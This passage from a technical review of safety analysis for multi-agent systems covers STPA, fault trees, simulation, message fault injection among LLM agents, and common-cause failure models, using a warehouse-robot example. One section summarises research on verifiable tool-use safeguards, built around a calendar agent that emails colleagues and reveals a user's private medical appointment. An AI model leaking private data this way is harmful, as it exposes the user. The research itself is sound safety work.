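A hazard may also depend on the order in which actions start and end, for instance if robot 6 starts to enter before robot 5 has finished. Kopeikin and colleagues list eight such rows, and in each one an event of the first controller comes before an event of the second. If the controllers aren't interchangeable, the reverse order adds eight more.

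For twelve robots, the count rises to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, combinations. An analyst who spent one minute on each would need about 140 working years. The order of events adds another 1,056 rows, even if the analyst compares only two robots at a time.

Kopeikin, in *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, his 2024 doctoral thesis at MIT, manages this growth with an algorithm based on abstraction, which also automates part of the work. Abstraction means leaving out distinctions that don't matter yet. The crossing shows how much this can save. Whether two robots end up in the crossing depends on how many enter, not on which ones they are or what they said beforehand. That leaves three cases:

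| Robots that enter | Combinations of two robots | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | H3 if it lasts and the queue reaches the escape route |
| One | 8 | Safe as far as H2 is concerned |
| Two or more | 4 | H2 |

There are still only three cases with twelve robots. The empty crossing is a gap, because no robot takes a required action. The crowded crossing is an overlap. Kopeikin also has analysts look for faulty transfers of authority and mismatches in authority.

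The analyst brings details back in when asking how a bad case could arise. Suppose robots 5 and 6 reach the crossing together and both send "after you". Each receives the other's message, takes it as permission and enters. The radio has worked as designed, and both robots have followed the rule. Of the nine dynamics, the problem is cognitive alignment, because each robot's process model has the other one waiting. A remedy would be a fixed order of priority, such as letting the lower-numbered robot go first when the messages cross.

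Pruning that treats the robots as interchangeable can miss hazards caused by differences between them. If one robot has a newer map, as in the case of the swapped crossing numbers, its "after you" may refer to the wrong crossing. An analyst who merged all twelve robots at the start would miss this unless the later, more detailed steps separated them again by map version.

### What the extensions have found

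Kopeikin tried STPA-Teaming on a design in which crewed and uncrewed aircraft work together, and found causal factors that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This is encouraging, but a second analysis often finds something new whatever method it uses, and Kopeikin also developed the method.

In *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System*, Bishop applied STPA and STPA-Teaming to a signalling channel. A laser link between two aircraft works only while each points accurately at the other, so both must control the channel together. The analysis found that the link could be lost through flawed coordination as well as failed components, so better hardware would address only some of the ways a fleet could lose a link it depends on.

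*Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) applied STPA-Coordination to a Norwegian training course for drone operators. During the five-day course, operators handled up to three drones and alternated between directing the mission and looking after the vehicles. The researchers used voice logs, system messages and observers' notes to analyse two sessions from February 2024, one of them cut short by strong gusts.

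The study reports problems in all nine elements of coordination, often in several at once. When operators swapped roles, they sometimes mistook an order for a colleague's suggestion, or the reverse, which delayed tasks. Alerts such as "new detection" were useful, but with several drones in the air there were sometimes so many that operators missed important cues. The drones' fallbacks for a lost link or a low battery worked reliably, but operators were unsure which sensor a drone would prioritize and whether it would continue its task.

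The fallback finding fits STPA's view of accidents well, since the drones would have passed a test that examined them alone. Stensrud and colleagues propose clearer displays of who has authority, better training and stronger fail-safe modules. They also write that such measures directly improved coordination, but their results describe proposals and do not compare operators before and after. The swarm was also small, with only three drones.

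### From a calendar agent's losses to enforceable rules

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) notes that researchers have only recently started to apply STPA to the most advanced AI systems. One question is whether the method still fits when nobody can read the controller's decision rules. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried it on three AI systems, including an early warning system for infections in premature babies and an image generator, and found that the steps carried over with a few adaptations. *RL-STPA* (2026) is more cautious about systems that learn by trial and error, and argues that analysts have to reinterpret the steps for a trained neural network. An analyst can say that a flawed control algorithm might grant a slot wrongly, but can't trace the flaw to a line of code if the algorithm is a neural network.

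Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, address such hazards by placing safeguards outside the model. Their example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts with three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email. The user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues. Each tool works as designed, but the email reveals the appointment.

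Doshi and colleagues start with the people affected and what they value, and turn each value into a loss. The user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. The other participants want to hear about changes in time, so a late notice is a loss too. From these they derive two requirements and then restate each as a rule that a program can check:

| Requirement | Checkable rule |
|---|---|
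| Emails contain only the essential details of an event, and nothing private unless the user has authorised it | Data that is private to the recipient must not reach the email tool |
| The agent promptly tells all the other participants about a change | One email to every participant must directly follow each change to an event |

A program separate from the agent would check each tool call before it runs. It would block some data flows, require others, allow harmless ones automatically, and ask the user about doubtful ones. The program needs a way to identify private data, so Doshi and colleagues propose that every tool label its data through an extension of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools.

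One study tested a simplified model of the system in Alloy, a program that searches all possible sequences of steps up to a set length. Alloy quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were left out, but none when they were included. Ordinary rescheduling still worked with the rules in place. The test covers only the design, since the program that would intercept real tool calls has not been built. That program would also let through a private event mislabelled "public".

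The rules also cover one agent at a time. Suppose Ann and Bob each have such an agent, and both agents can change a meeting in a shared calendar. Ann's agent moves the meeting from noon to three o'clock, where it clashes with something in Bob's calendar, so Bob's agent moves it back to noon. The agents could repeat this indefinitely without breaking either rule, because each change comes with a correct email to every participant and reveals nothing private. A search for unsafe combinations would be more likely to find this problem, because two controllers have authority over one event.

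### Labour, judgement and missing probabilities

STPA can produce a large volume of results. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), a study of electric aircraft that take off vertically, identified 317 unsafe control actions in British airspace. In the last step, the analysts developed scenarios for only the 110 most important, which still yielded 377 causal factors and 432 requirements. Prioritising makes the work manageable, but it left the other 207 actions without scenarios, and the analysts ranked the actions before working out what could cause them.

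Wijayratne (2024), in a presentation on using STPA for flight tests, reports that the team had little trouble identifying losses and hazards or drawing the control diagram. When they had to identify unsafe control actions and scenarios, they didn't know where to start, struggled to agree, took far too long and lost interest. They could argue that some unsafe control actions fit more than one of the four types, and they couldn't tell when they had finished.

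Leveson and Thomas, by contrast, write that STPA took much less time and money than traditional methods in comparisons, and found every scenario those methods found plus many more. However, they are the method's leading advocates, and the evidence they cite is presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops. Both accounts could be true if experienced analysts work much faster than beginners. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) accepts that the method is valuable but considers its cost the main obstacle to wider use, which is one reason for the interest in automating it.

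The results also depend on who does the analysis, as they do with HAZOP. Defenders can reply that the method tolerates some mistakes. For example, if an analyst labels a command as feedback, step 3 will skip it, but step 4 should find the same problem when the analyst considers missing feedback. Listing every variable in a process model also helps, because the analyst can then work through the contexts mechanically. But neither safeguard helps with a variable that nobody has listed. If the warehouse analysts leave the fire alarm out of the reservation service's process model, they can check every combination of the remaining variables and still miss the evacuation.

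Finally, STPA gives no probabilities, which its supporters regard as honest. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk* (2021), a thesis on the US Department of Defense's risk matrix, argues that such matrices overlook hazards that nobody can quantify. Leveson and Thomas add that calculating a probability requires failures to occur at random, and that neither software nor people fail that way. For example, the expiry rule at crossing 4 will treat an occupied crossing as free every time a robot stands in it for longer than its slot.

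But an operator with 432 requirements and a limited budget has to decide what to do first. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking entries by the losses they lead to, but this doesn't help the operator choose between two that could both kill someone. Some of the missing numbers are also easy to get. The rule may be deterministic, but people step in front of robots at some rate, and the operator could use the warehouse's logs to find how often a robot has stood in a crossing for more than ten seconds.

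## How is a fault traced through the agents to its consequence?

A worksheet row or an STPA scenario usually links a fault to a loss with only a sentence. To find out how often the fault leads to the loss, or which safeguard lies between them, analysts have to trace the fault from agent to agent. They can do this on paper with logic diagrams, in a simulation of the agents, or on real software by corrupting a message and recording what happens.

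### Fault trees and cut sets

H. A. Watson devised the fault tree at Bell Laboratories in 1962 for a study of the launch controls of the American Minuteman missile. Engineers call the unwanted event at the top of the tree the top event. The faults at the bottom, which the analyst does not break down further, are basic events.

For the warehouse, take a collision between two robots at a crossing as the top event. (It is not one of the two listed losses, but a wreck could injure someone or block the escape route.) For a collision, a robot has to enter an occupied crossing and its stop sensor has to fail. The robot might enter because its position is wrong and it overruns the line, or because the reservation service has granted the slot twice. Suppose these invented probabilities apply each time two robots approach a crossing together:

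| Label | Basic event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| F | The position feed is wrong | 0.001 |
| D | The reservation service grants the slot twice | 0.0001 |
| S | The stop sensor fails | 0.01 |

The tree then amounts to one expression:

Collision = (F OR D) AND S

A cut set is a set of basic faults that together are enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any fault would make the set insufficient. This tree has two minimal cut sets, {F, S} and {D, S}. If the faults are independent, the analyst multiplies the probabilities within each set and adds the results, which gives 0.00001 + 0.000001 = 0.000011. This sum is slightly too high because it double-counts the cases in which both sets occur, but the difference is negligible at these probabilities.

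Now suppose the robots keep stopping for the ends of shelves. An engineer changes the sensor software so that it ignores any object where the map shows a shelf. To look up the map, the software needs the robot's position, which comes from the ceiling cameras. A robot with a wrong position can now mistake another robot for a shelf and drive on. In the worst case this happens whenever the position is wrong, so either S or F is enough to defeat the sensor:

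Collision = (F OR D) AND (S OR F)

Multiplying this out gives {F}, {F, S}, {D, F} and {D, S}. F alone is enough, so {F, S} and {D, F} are not minimal.

| | Sensor works on its own | Sensor also uses the position feed |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal cut sets | {F, S} and {D, S} | {F} and {D, S} |
| Collisions that involve a wrong position | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| Collisions that involve a double grant | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
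| Total | 0.000011 | 0.001001 |

The probability of a collision is about 91 times higher. If robots meet at crossings 1,000 times a day, collisions increase from one every three months to one a day.

The calculation works only if F is identified as the same event in both branches. If two analysts each draw one branch, one may write "position feed wrong" and the other "bad input to sensor". A program that treats these as independent events multiplies 0.0011 by 0.011 and gives 0.000012, which wrongly suggests that the engineer's change hardly mattered. If analysts suspect a shared cause but cannot name it, they can add a general allowance for it, such as the beta factor.

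Cut sets also help to decide what to improve. Before the change, a sensor ten times as reliable would have cut collisions to a tenth. Now it would reduce them by less than 0.1%, because a wrong position alone causes almost all of them. It also helps to test the worst-case assumption. If only one in ten wrong positions makes the robot mistake its neighbour for a shelf, the total is about 0.00011, which is ten times the original figure rather than 91 times.

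A probability of 0.001 is an average, so it doesn't show how the faults are spread over time. The feed might be wrong for 86 seconds every day, or for one stretch of nearly nine hours a year. The tree gives the same total either way. In the second case, though, nearly all the collisions would happen on one day, and the operator might go for months believing the crossings were safe.

### Event trees

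An event tree works forwards from an initiating event, and the analyst draws a branch wherever more than one thing could happen next. After an engine fault on the runway, for instance, the tree might branch on whether the crew rejects the take-off. Each path ends in an outcome, and the path's probability is the product of the probabilities along it.

Suppose a warehouse robot has entered an occupied crossing. In one case in a hundred, the stop sensor fails and the robots collide. In the other 99, they stop face to face. The fault tree for a collision omits these 99 cases because its top event, the collision, doesn't occur. The event tree includes them on another branch, where either the shift supervisor frees the robots in time or a fire alarm goes off while they are still blocking the escape route.

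The probability on that branch depends on why the robot entered. If one slot was granted twice, the supervisor has one pair of robots to free. If the position feed is wrong, a pair may be stuck at every crossing, and the last pair to be freed will wait much longer. Using one average probability for both causes will overstate the risk from a double grant and understate it for a wrong feed.

### HiP-HOPS: building the tree from the parts

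Drawing fault trees by hand is slow, and every design change makes them out of date. In the late 1990s, Yiannis Papadopoulos and colleagues at the University of York developed Hierarchically Performed Hazard Origin and Propagation Studies (HiP-HOPS), which generates the trees from a model of the design. The engineer attaches short failure expressions to each component in the model. Each expression states how a deviation at the component's output can arise from its own faults or from deviations at its inputs. The deviations are much like SHARD's, such as an omission or a wrong value.

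For the original crossing, the expressions might be:

| Component | Deviation at its output | Arises from |
|---|---|---|
| Camera service | Wrong position | Tilted camera |
| Reservation service | Slot granted twice | Records lost in a restart |
| Robot's drive | Robot enters an occupied crossing | Wrong position at the input OR slot granted twice at the input |
| Stop sensor | No stop command | Blind sensor |

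The program starts with the collision, which happens only if both of the last two deviations occur. For the drive, it finds the cause "wrong position at the input", follows the connection back to the camera service and replaces that cause with "tilted camera". It repeats this until only basic faults remain, then reduces the tree to its minimal cut sets. The same set of robot expressions is used for all twelve robots.

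When the engineer connects the camera service to the stop sensor and adds "OR wrong position at the input" to the sensor's expression, the program rebuilds the tree. Both branches now end at the same tilted camera, without anyone having to notice that two labels mean the same thing. But the program follows only the connections in the model, so if dust can blind every sensor, or all the robots load one faulty map, someone has to add that to the model before the program can trace it.

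Lisagor (2010), in *Failure Logic Modelling*, proposes a common framework for methods of this kind. Analysts can also combine a guide-word search with fault trees, as Ul Muram, Javed and Punnekkat did in *System of Systems Hazard Analysis Using HAZOP and FTA* for a quarry where separate machines work together.

All these methods have difficulty with agents that react to each other. When robots 5 and 6 block each other, each stands still because of the other. Tracing the expressions backwards then leads in a circle and never reaches a basic fault, so the analyst or the program has to cut the loop somewhere. Ordinary fault trees also don't represent the duration or order of events. The earlier scenario at crossing 4, where a person held up robot 3 until its slot ran out, depends entirely on timing. An analyst could add "person delays robot beyond its slot" as a basic event, but only after thinking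 of the scenario.

### Running the whole fleet in a simulation

Some losses depend on so many agents that a tree is little help. *Engineering Safety-Critical Complex Systems* (Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly, 2008) discusses artificial platelets, tiny devices that doctors would inject to help a wound clot. A platelet could be built to destroy itself when it detected that it had left the bloodstream, but it could not easily detect that it was part of an oversized clot, because that depends on what many other platelets have done. A treatment might use billions of platelets, and the paper concludes that there is no simple way to convert an acceptable accident rate for the patient into an acceptable failure rate for one platelet.

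A simulation shows what happens when the agents interact. *System of systems hazard analysis using simulation and machine learning* (Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly, 2006) proposes a way to search the results. The analyst models the agents, injects failures in many combinations and records which runs end in an accident. A machine learning program then looks for rules that distinguish those runs from the rest. The paper illustrates the method with a military case and describes the method's findings as potential causal relationships.

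Suppose the warehouse analysts simulate 20,000 shifts, and the program reports that robots usually block the escape route when the radio loses more than 5% of messages and more than eight robots are carrying goods. Neither condition alone causes much trouble. The analysts replay some of those shifts and find that lost grants make robots repeat their requests, which delays the grants for everyone else. They need the replay because the program can also report side effects of the problem. If queues drain the batteries, for example, it might report low batteries as a warning sign, although charging them would not shorten the queues.

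Estimating the probability of a rare accident takes many simulation runs. With a collision probability of 0.000011, the analysts would have to simulate about nine million encounters to see 100 collisions, and their estimate would still have a typical error of 10%. Steering the simulation towards dangerous situations is often more efficient. Alexander later worked with Xueyi Zou and John McDermid on a test method that does this by combining simulation with a search algorithm to examine how drones resolve conflicts in the air.

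### Which hazards fit into a simulation?

Air traffic researchers have checked how many known hazards such a simulation could represent. In *Modelling of potential hazards in agent-based safety risk analysis*, Blom, Stroeve and Bosse (2013) started from a Dutch database of more than 4,000 hazards, many of them suggested by pilots, controllers and other experts in brainstorming sessions. Removing duplicates and local details left 525. The researchers considered which model constructs could represent each hazard in a random half of these. Their agents include people as well as technical systems, and a construct is a building block for a simulated agent, such as a rule for how a controller chooses between tasks.

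| Constructs available | Hazards modelled well | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 already in use | 58% | 11% | 30% |
| 11 more from another research group | 80% | 7% | 14% |
| 14 new ones | 92% | 6% | Under 3% |

The most useful construct, needed for 41.4% of the hazards, tracks what each agent believes about the others. It can represent two control centres with different versions of an aircraft's planned route, or a controller who is wrong about what a pilot intends. Blom and colleagues compare the spread of such errors to a game in which people whisper a sentence from one to the next. The construct for the operating modes of technical systems, including failures, covered 19.9%. In this sample, more hazards involved mismatched beliefs than equipment faults, though a list of hazards does not show how often each one occurs.

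The 92% is probably too high for hazards the researchers have not seen, because they devised the last 14 constructs specifically for hazards the others did not cover, and ten of the 38 constructs represent only one hazard each. They kept the other half of the list for a later check. The percentages also come from what the paper calls "mental simulation", in which analysts reasoned about whether a model could reproduce a hazard, without running the model.

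Analysts can leave a hazard out of the simulation and estimate afterwards how much it would change the result. This keeps the model simpler, but Blom and colleagues warn that it can miss behaviour that arises only when the agents interact.

Results can depend strongly on the method. *Systemic accident risk assessment in air traffic by Monte Carlo simulation* (2009) showed how to estimate risk from many random runs of a simulation of interacting agents, using the example of a runway incursion, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it should not be. Stroeve, Blom and Bakker (2013), in *Contrasting safety assessments of a runway incursion scenario*, compared simulation with an analysis based on sequences of events. According to Blom and colleagues, the two methods gave considerably different risk estimates, and simulation had many advantages. However, Blom and colleagues helped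 develop the simulation method, and the difference between the estimates does not show which is more accurate.

A simulation also depends on its builders' assumptions. If the simulated people in the warehouse walk at a steady speed and never stop to read a label, robot 3 will always clear the crossing in time. If the simulated stop sensor fails independently of the position feed, nine million encounters will appear to confirm the figure of 0.000011, even though the real sensor uses the feed. The platelet designers would have a harder problem, because they would also need a reasonable model of the patient's immune system.

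### Damaging real messages

Fault injection avoids some of these assumptions by using the actual software. Engineers deliberately introduce a fault and observe its effects. They have long done this with processors, memory and networks, and some companies do it on live services.

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to messages between LLM agents in more than 29,000 runs. They gave small teams of agents 100 tasks from existing benchmarks. The tasks involved using an online shop, its administration pages or a discussion forum, repairing software, or doing office work. In every team, a worker agent received a request, used tools, read their output and passed on evidence for the final decision. The researchers placed an interceptor between sender and receiver so they could change a message without changing the agents.

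They compared three layouts:

- sequential: a planner instructs the worker, the worker sends evidence to a verifier, and the verifier passes it to a decision agent
- flat: the same chain, plus a direct link on which the worker's evidence also goes to the decision agent
- hierarchical: a supervisor instructs the worker, receives the evidence, and does the checking and deciding itself

The main experiment tested six faults. One was a lost request. The other five affected the evidence the worker handed over, which could get lost, miss its deadline, arrive incomplete, arrive with altered content, or be replaced by an old message. The experiment used three language models and ran every combination of task, layout, fault and model three times. In 318 of the 16,200 planned runs, the fault never reached its target. Of the remaining 15,882 runs, 80.2% ended in failure.

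| Layout | Tasks completed despite a fault |
|---|---|
| Flat | 53.0% |
| Sequential | 3.3% |
| Hierarchical | 3.2% |

The 80.2% failure rate depends on this choice of layouts and faults. It would have been 47% with the flat layout alone and about 97% with the other two. In 1,457 runs, the researchers recorded that the fault affected the team's later work, but the task still succeeded.

In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues disturbed the network carrying the agents' messages. Of the 3,600 disturbances, 36.0% had no recorded effect on what an agent received. A constant delay sometimes made a message late and sometimes caused a timeout. Lost data and broken connections also caused timeouts, so an analyst who finds "timeout" in an agent's log can't infer the cause from that alone. Corrupted network data never appeared as corrupted content in these runs, so an analyst building a fault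 tree should not assume that radio interference leads to a wrong value.

### Failures without a warning

Some faults caused an immediate error or stopped the work. Others left a message that looked normal, and the agents carried on. Zhou and colleagues had complete detection records for 8,335 failures, about two-thirds of the total. In 20.7% of these there was no immediate signal, but the share varied greatly with the fault:

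| Fault | Failures with no immediate signal |
|---|---|
| Evidence arrives with parts missing | 76.2% |
| Evidence arrives with altered content | 26.3% |
| An old message arrives instead | 10.0% |
| The request gets lost | 2.3% |
| The evidence gets lost or misses its deadline | 0% |

A program waiting for a message can detect that none has arrived, but it can detect that part of a message is missing only if it has a definition of what the message should contain.

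Some of these failures are less serious than they sound, because for many tasks a correct answer counted as a success only if the required evidence had also arrived. In one forum task, the final answer was right, but the run counted as a failure because the verifier had accepted a message that lacked three required items. An auditor would probably agree with that rule, but a customer who only wanted the answer might never notice the missing items.

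The flat layout removed few of the silent failures. In a matched comparison, 94.6% of sequential runs failed, compared with 32.1% of flat runs. Silent failures fell only from 17.6% of all runs to 16.6%, so they made up more than half of the failures in the flat layout. An operator who adds a second path may therefore see far fewer errors and wrongly conclude that nearly all the bad results are gone.

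The most harmful fault also depended on the task. Even in the flat layout, altered content caused 99.6% of shopping runs to fail but only 3.1% of software repairs. When parts of the evidence were missing, 53.0% of shopping runs and all of the software repairs failed. A single severity rank for "wrong value" across a whole message queue would be badly wrong for some of the tasks that use it.

### Why a second path helped more than another model

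An agent cannot use evidence it never receives, however capable its language model is. In 1,408 cases that the researchers could compare across all layouts and models, changing the model rescued 0.2% to 4.5% of failed runs. Changing to the flat layout rescued 19.3% to 27.0%, and these were mostly different runs.

Where the fault occurs explains most of this difference. The direct link in the flat layout carries a copy of the evidence from before the interceptor. When the evidence was lost on the ordinary path, the flat layout's success rate was about 66 percentage points higher than that of the others. When the request or a tool's result was lost instead, the worker had no proper evidence to send on either path, and the difference was less than one point. Five of the six faults in the main experiment occurred at the point that the direct link bypasses, so the 53.0% does not show that flat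 teams have a general advantage.

A later tool call can also serve as a second path for lost information. In the tasks on the shop's administration pages, the worker calls its tools repeatedly. Zhou and colleagues examined 110 of one model's sequential and hierarchical runs in which a tool's result was lost. In 82 of them, another table of results arrived later, and 74 of those runs succeeded. All 28 runs without a later table failed.

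The comparison of models is narrower, covering only DeepSeek V4 Flash and two versions of Qwen with 27 and 9 billion parameters. None of the three was among the strongest models available in 2026. Model choice mattered more within the flat layout, where good evidence was still available. A stronger model might also detect that evidence was missing and request it again, if the team's software allowed this.

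### When recovery fails

Zhou and colleagues also tested two kinds of protection. One resends lost messages and discards duplicates. The other checks whether the evidence is complete and consistent, and fetches it again if not. Of the 106 failures in this part of the study, resending fixed 72 and checking fixed the other 34, with no overlap. Resending doesn't help when part of a message is missing, because the new copy has the same gap.

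Checking works only if the agents can still obtain good evidence from somewhere. The researchers tested this by widening the reach of one fault, with 18 runs for each entry:

| What the fault corrupts | Sequential: successes without and with protection | Flat: successes without and with protection |
|---|---|---|
| The first handover of evidence | 0 and 18 | 18 and 18 |
| The handover and every later attempt to fetch the evidence | 0 and 0 | 18 and 18 |
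| Every path for evidence | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

These results follow the same logic as the warehouse's stop sensor. Without protection, a bad handover in the sequential layout is a cut set of one, meaning it can cause the failure by itself. In the flat layout, the direct link must also fail, so the cut set has two faults. A single fault that affects both paths is again a cut set of one, because the second path doesn't protect against it.

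Errors can also go unnoticed when a task succeeds. In one set of flat runs, every task succeeded even though an agent accepted wrong evidence in 97.2% of the runs, because the direct link compensated each time. A tester who recorded only the final results would have found nothing to repair, and the errors might be noticed only when the direct link failed.

### How close are the tests to real use?

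The study does not estimate how often messages go wrong in use, because the researchers chose the faults and tried to inject one into every run except the clean controls. Many working systems already resend lost messages, which would prevent some of the failures in the main experiment. Missing or altered content is likely to be the harder problem in practice. The benchmark tasks came with a list of the required evidence, so a program could check for gaps, but there is no such list when an office assistant summarises a long email thread for another agent.

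Zhou and colleagues limit their conclusions to the settings they tested, which all used one software framework, AutoGen. The teams were small and mostly passed messages along fixed routes, and the faults affected one team at a time. When many agents read from one outdated telemetry store, an agent that fetches its evidence again will get the same outdated reading.

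## When can one cause defeat every agent at once?

In a common-cause failure, one cause defeats two or more components, so a spare or a second opinion may not help. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015), a study of safety equipment on Norwegian oil and gas installations, distinguishes the root cause from the coupling factor. The root cause is the basic reason why a component fails, and the coupling factor is whatever the components have in common that lets the cause reach several of them.

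For example, sand in an oil pipe can wear out a valve. If two similar valves sit in the same pipe, both may fail at about the same time. The sand is the root cause and the shared pipe is the coupling factor, which would do no harm if the pipe carried no sand. The twelve warehouse robots have several coupling factors:

| Coupling factor | Possible root cause | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same software | The stop-sensor program misreads black plastic film | No robot stops for a pallet wrapped in it |
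| Same location | A burst pipe sprays one aisle | The robots in that aisle lose their stop sensors |
| Same input | A ceiling camera tilts | All robots beneath it are 40 centimetres off |
| Same update | An overnight update sets the wrong braking distance | All twelve stop too late the next morning |

An operator can remove the root cause or block the coupling that lets it affect several components at once. A sand filter removes a root cause. Nobody can stop sea spray from reaching an oil platform, but a shield can keep it from soaking a whole row of detectors. *A cause-coupling-defense approach to common cause failures*, which describes research for the US nuclear regulator, organises the subject in the same way.

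In a cascade, by contrast, one failure causes the next. If a robot's battery dies in a narrow aisle, the robot behind it stops, and so does the one behind that. exida's *ISO 26262 Independence and Related Terms* describes common-cause failures as parallel and cascading failures as sequential. Designers can interrupt a cascade between steps, for instance by keeping a gap between robots, but a gap doesn't help when all twelve robots lose their positions in the same second.

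Safety engineers for road vehicles distinguish freedom from interference from independence. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Dependent Failure Analysis for Safety-Critical IP and SoCs*, element B is free of interference from element A if no failure of A can make B fail. The two are independent only if, in addition, no single root cause can make both fail. Two robots that never meet or exchange messages may be free of interference, but they aren't independent if they get their positions from the same camera service.

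Whether a failure counts as common-cause depends partly on where the analyst draws the boundary. Hauge and colleagues describe emergency valves that closed too slowly during a fire. This looked like a typical common-cause failure until investigators found that one hydraulic unit powered all the valves and that a recent overhaul had probably left air in its lines. Hauge and colleagues conclude that reliability calculations should ideally treat such a unit as a separate source of failure. The same applies to the camera service. The beta factor then covers only shared causes that nobody has identified.

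### The beta factor

The beta factor, β, is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause shared with its redundant partners. A component that fails at rate λ has an independent failure rate of (1 − β)λ and a common-cause failure rate of βλ. The same split works for failure probabilities.

Suppose a robot has two stop sensors, either of which is enough to stop it. Each fails with probability 0.01, and β, the fraction of those failures that come from a shared cause, is 0.1. The probability that a shared cause disables both sensors is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Each sensor also fails independently with probability 0.009, so the probability that both fail separately is 0.009² = 0.000081. The total probability that both fail is therefore about 0.00108. Assuming full independence would give 0.01² = 0.0001, which is too low by a factor of almost eleven.

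| Sensors | All fail, if independent | All fail, if β is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00108 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.00100 |
| 12 | 10⁻²⁴ | 0.00100 |

A third sensor reduces the probability by only 7%, and further sensors make practically no difference. Halving β to 0.05 would reduce the probability for two sensors by 45%, to 0.00059.

In the model, a common cause always defeats every component. Hauge and colleagues note that this is often wrong in practice, since a cause may defeat only two or three components in a group of four. Rausand's lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures*, list several models that allow for this. In the binomial failure rate model, shocks hit the whole group, and each component fails with a fixed probability at each shock. If that probability is one half, a shock will disable six of the twelve robots on average, and only one shock in 4,096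 will disable all twelve. The multiple Greek letter model adds factors such as the chance that a cause which has defeated two components also defeats a third. The alpha-factor model uses the shares of failure events that involve exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. The multiple beta-factor model adjusts β for the number of components.

An analyst should choose among these models based on the losses being analysed. Two stranded robots may be enough to block the warehouse's escape route, so a model that considers only the failure of all twelve would miss most of the ways the route could be blocked.

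Components can also belong to several groups. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022) examines a nuclear protection system with 16 identical logic processors. One cause might disable all 16, only the four in one division of the plant, or only the two in one rack. The paper gives each group its own beta factor and adds the factors together.

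In the warehouse, 5% of stop-sensor failures might come from software that all twelve robots run, 3% from a bad batch of sensors fitted to four of them, and 2% from a dusty charging dock that two of those four use. The betas add up to 0.1, as before, but the probability that one cause defeats all twelve robots is 0.0005, half of what the simple model gives. The probability is 0.0008 for the four robots with sensors from the bad batch, and 0.001 for the two that also use the dusty dock.

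### Where do beta values come from?

Ideally, analysts would estimate β by counting failures, but shared failures are rare and records are often poor, so they usually score the design instead. In a method that R. A. Humphreys published in 1987, the analyst grades a system on eight factors that help prevent common-cause failures. In the version of the scoring table used in the nuclear study, the worst grade on every factor gives a β of 30% and the best gives 0.1%. Reliability engineers set the factors' weights by judgement.

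IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, also uses a checklist to estimate β. The checklist has 37 scored questions about eight kinds of defence, according to Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat in *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*. For sensors and for final elements such as valves, the resulting β is between 1% and 10%. Hauge and colleagues find the checklist rather insensitive, because an engineer may separate two components better and still get the same β.

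They compared such assumptions with experience by going through some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six installations. They looked for dangerous failures that only a test or a real emergency would reveal. Some of the results were:

| Equipment | Such failures | Of these, in common-cause events | New β | Earlier handbook β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 12% | 5% |
| Pressure safety valves | 148 | 32 | 11% | 5% |
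| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 20% | 5% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 15% | 7% |

The new values are two to four times the old ones, so earlier calculations for redundant equipment were probably too optimistic. The new values are also uncertain. Some installations had no common-cause events for a type of equipment, while others had a great many. The value of β also depends on the formula. Of 54 failed level transmitters, 13 had failed in three common-cause events, one of which involved nine transmitters. Three accepted formulas give β values of 24%, 13% and 18% from these figures.

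These numbers are a weak basis for conclusions about robots or LLM agents. Valves and gas detectors stay much the same for years, whereas an operator may replace a fleet's software before enough failures have occurred to count. Even the oil and gas study left out the logic units that process the sensor signals, because the records did not identify them properly and contained too few failures. The nuclear study did estimate a failure probability for software, 0.000187 for one type of fault, but based it largely on the quality of the development process. According to that study, scarce data makes reliance on expert judgement almost inevitable.

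A β of 10% is too low for some software faults. If two robots run identical programs that always respond to the same input in the same way, a programming error that defeats one will defeat the other whenever it receives the same input, so β is 1 for this kind of fault.

An analyst can still use the model to check whether a decision depends on β. For the two stop sensors, β values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3 give joint failure probabilities of 0.00059, 0.00108 and 0.00305. If only the lowest probability is acceptable, the operator needs better evidence or a different design.

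### Searching for shared causes

Civil aviation has long required analysts to search for shared causes as well as calculate failure probabilities. *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), says that no single failure may lead to a catastrophe. Each catastrophic condition must also have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. Two independent channels that each fail once in 100,000 hours would meet that target by a factor of ten. If just 1% of each channel's failures came from a shared cause (a β of 1%), the joint probability would rise to one in ten million, a hundred times the target. The FAA considers a calculation alone generally insufficient, and expects analysts to consider multiple failures from a common cause.

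It accepts the methods in ARP 4761, a document from the engineering association SAE, which divides the search into three parts:

- Zonal safety analysis goes through the aircraft one space at a time and considers what the equipment there could do to its neighbours. Johansson, Tengroth and Hjelmstedt (2014), in *On the Use of Qualitative Methods for Common Cause Analysis*, write from their experience at the aircraft maker Saab that analyses based on schematics don't sufficiently cover the effects of physical installation, especially where space is tight.
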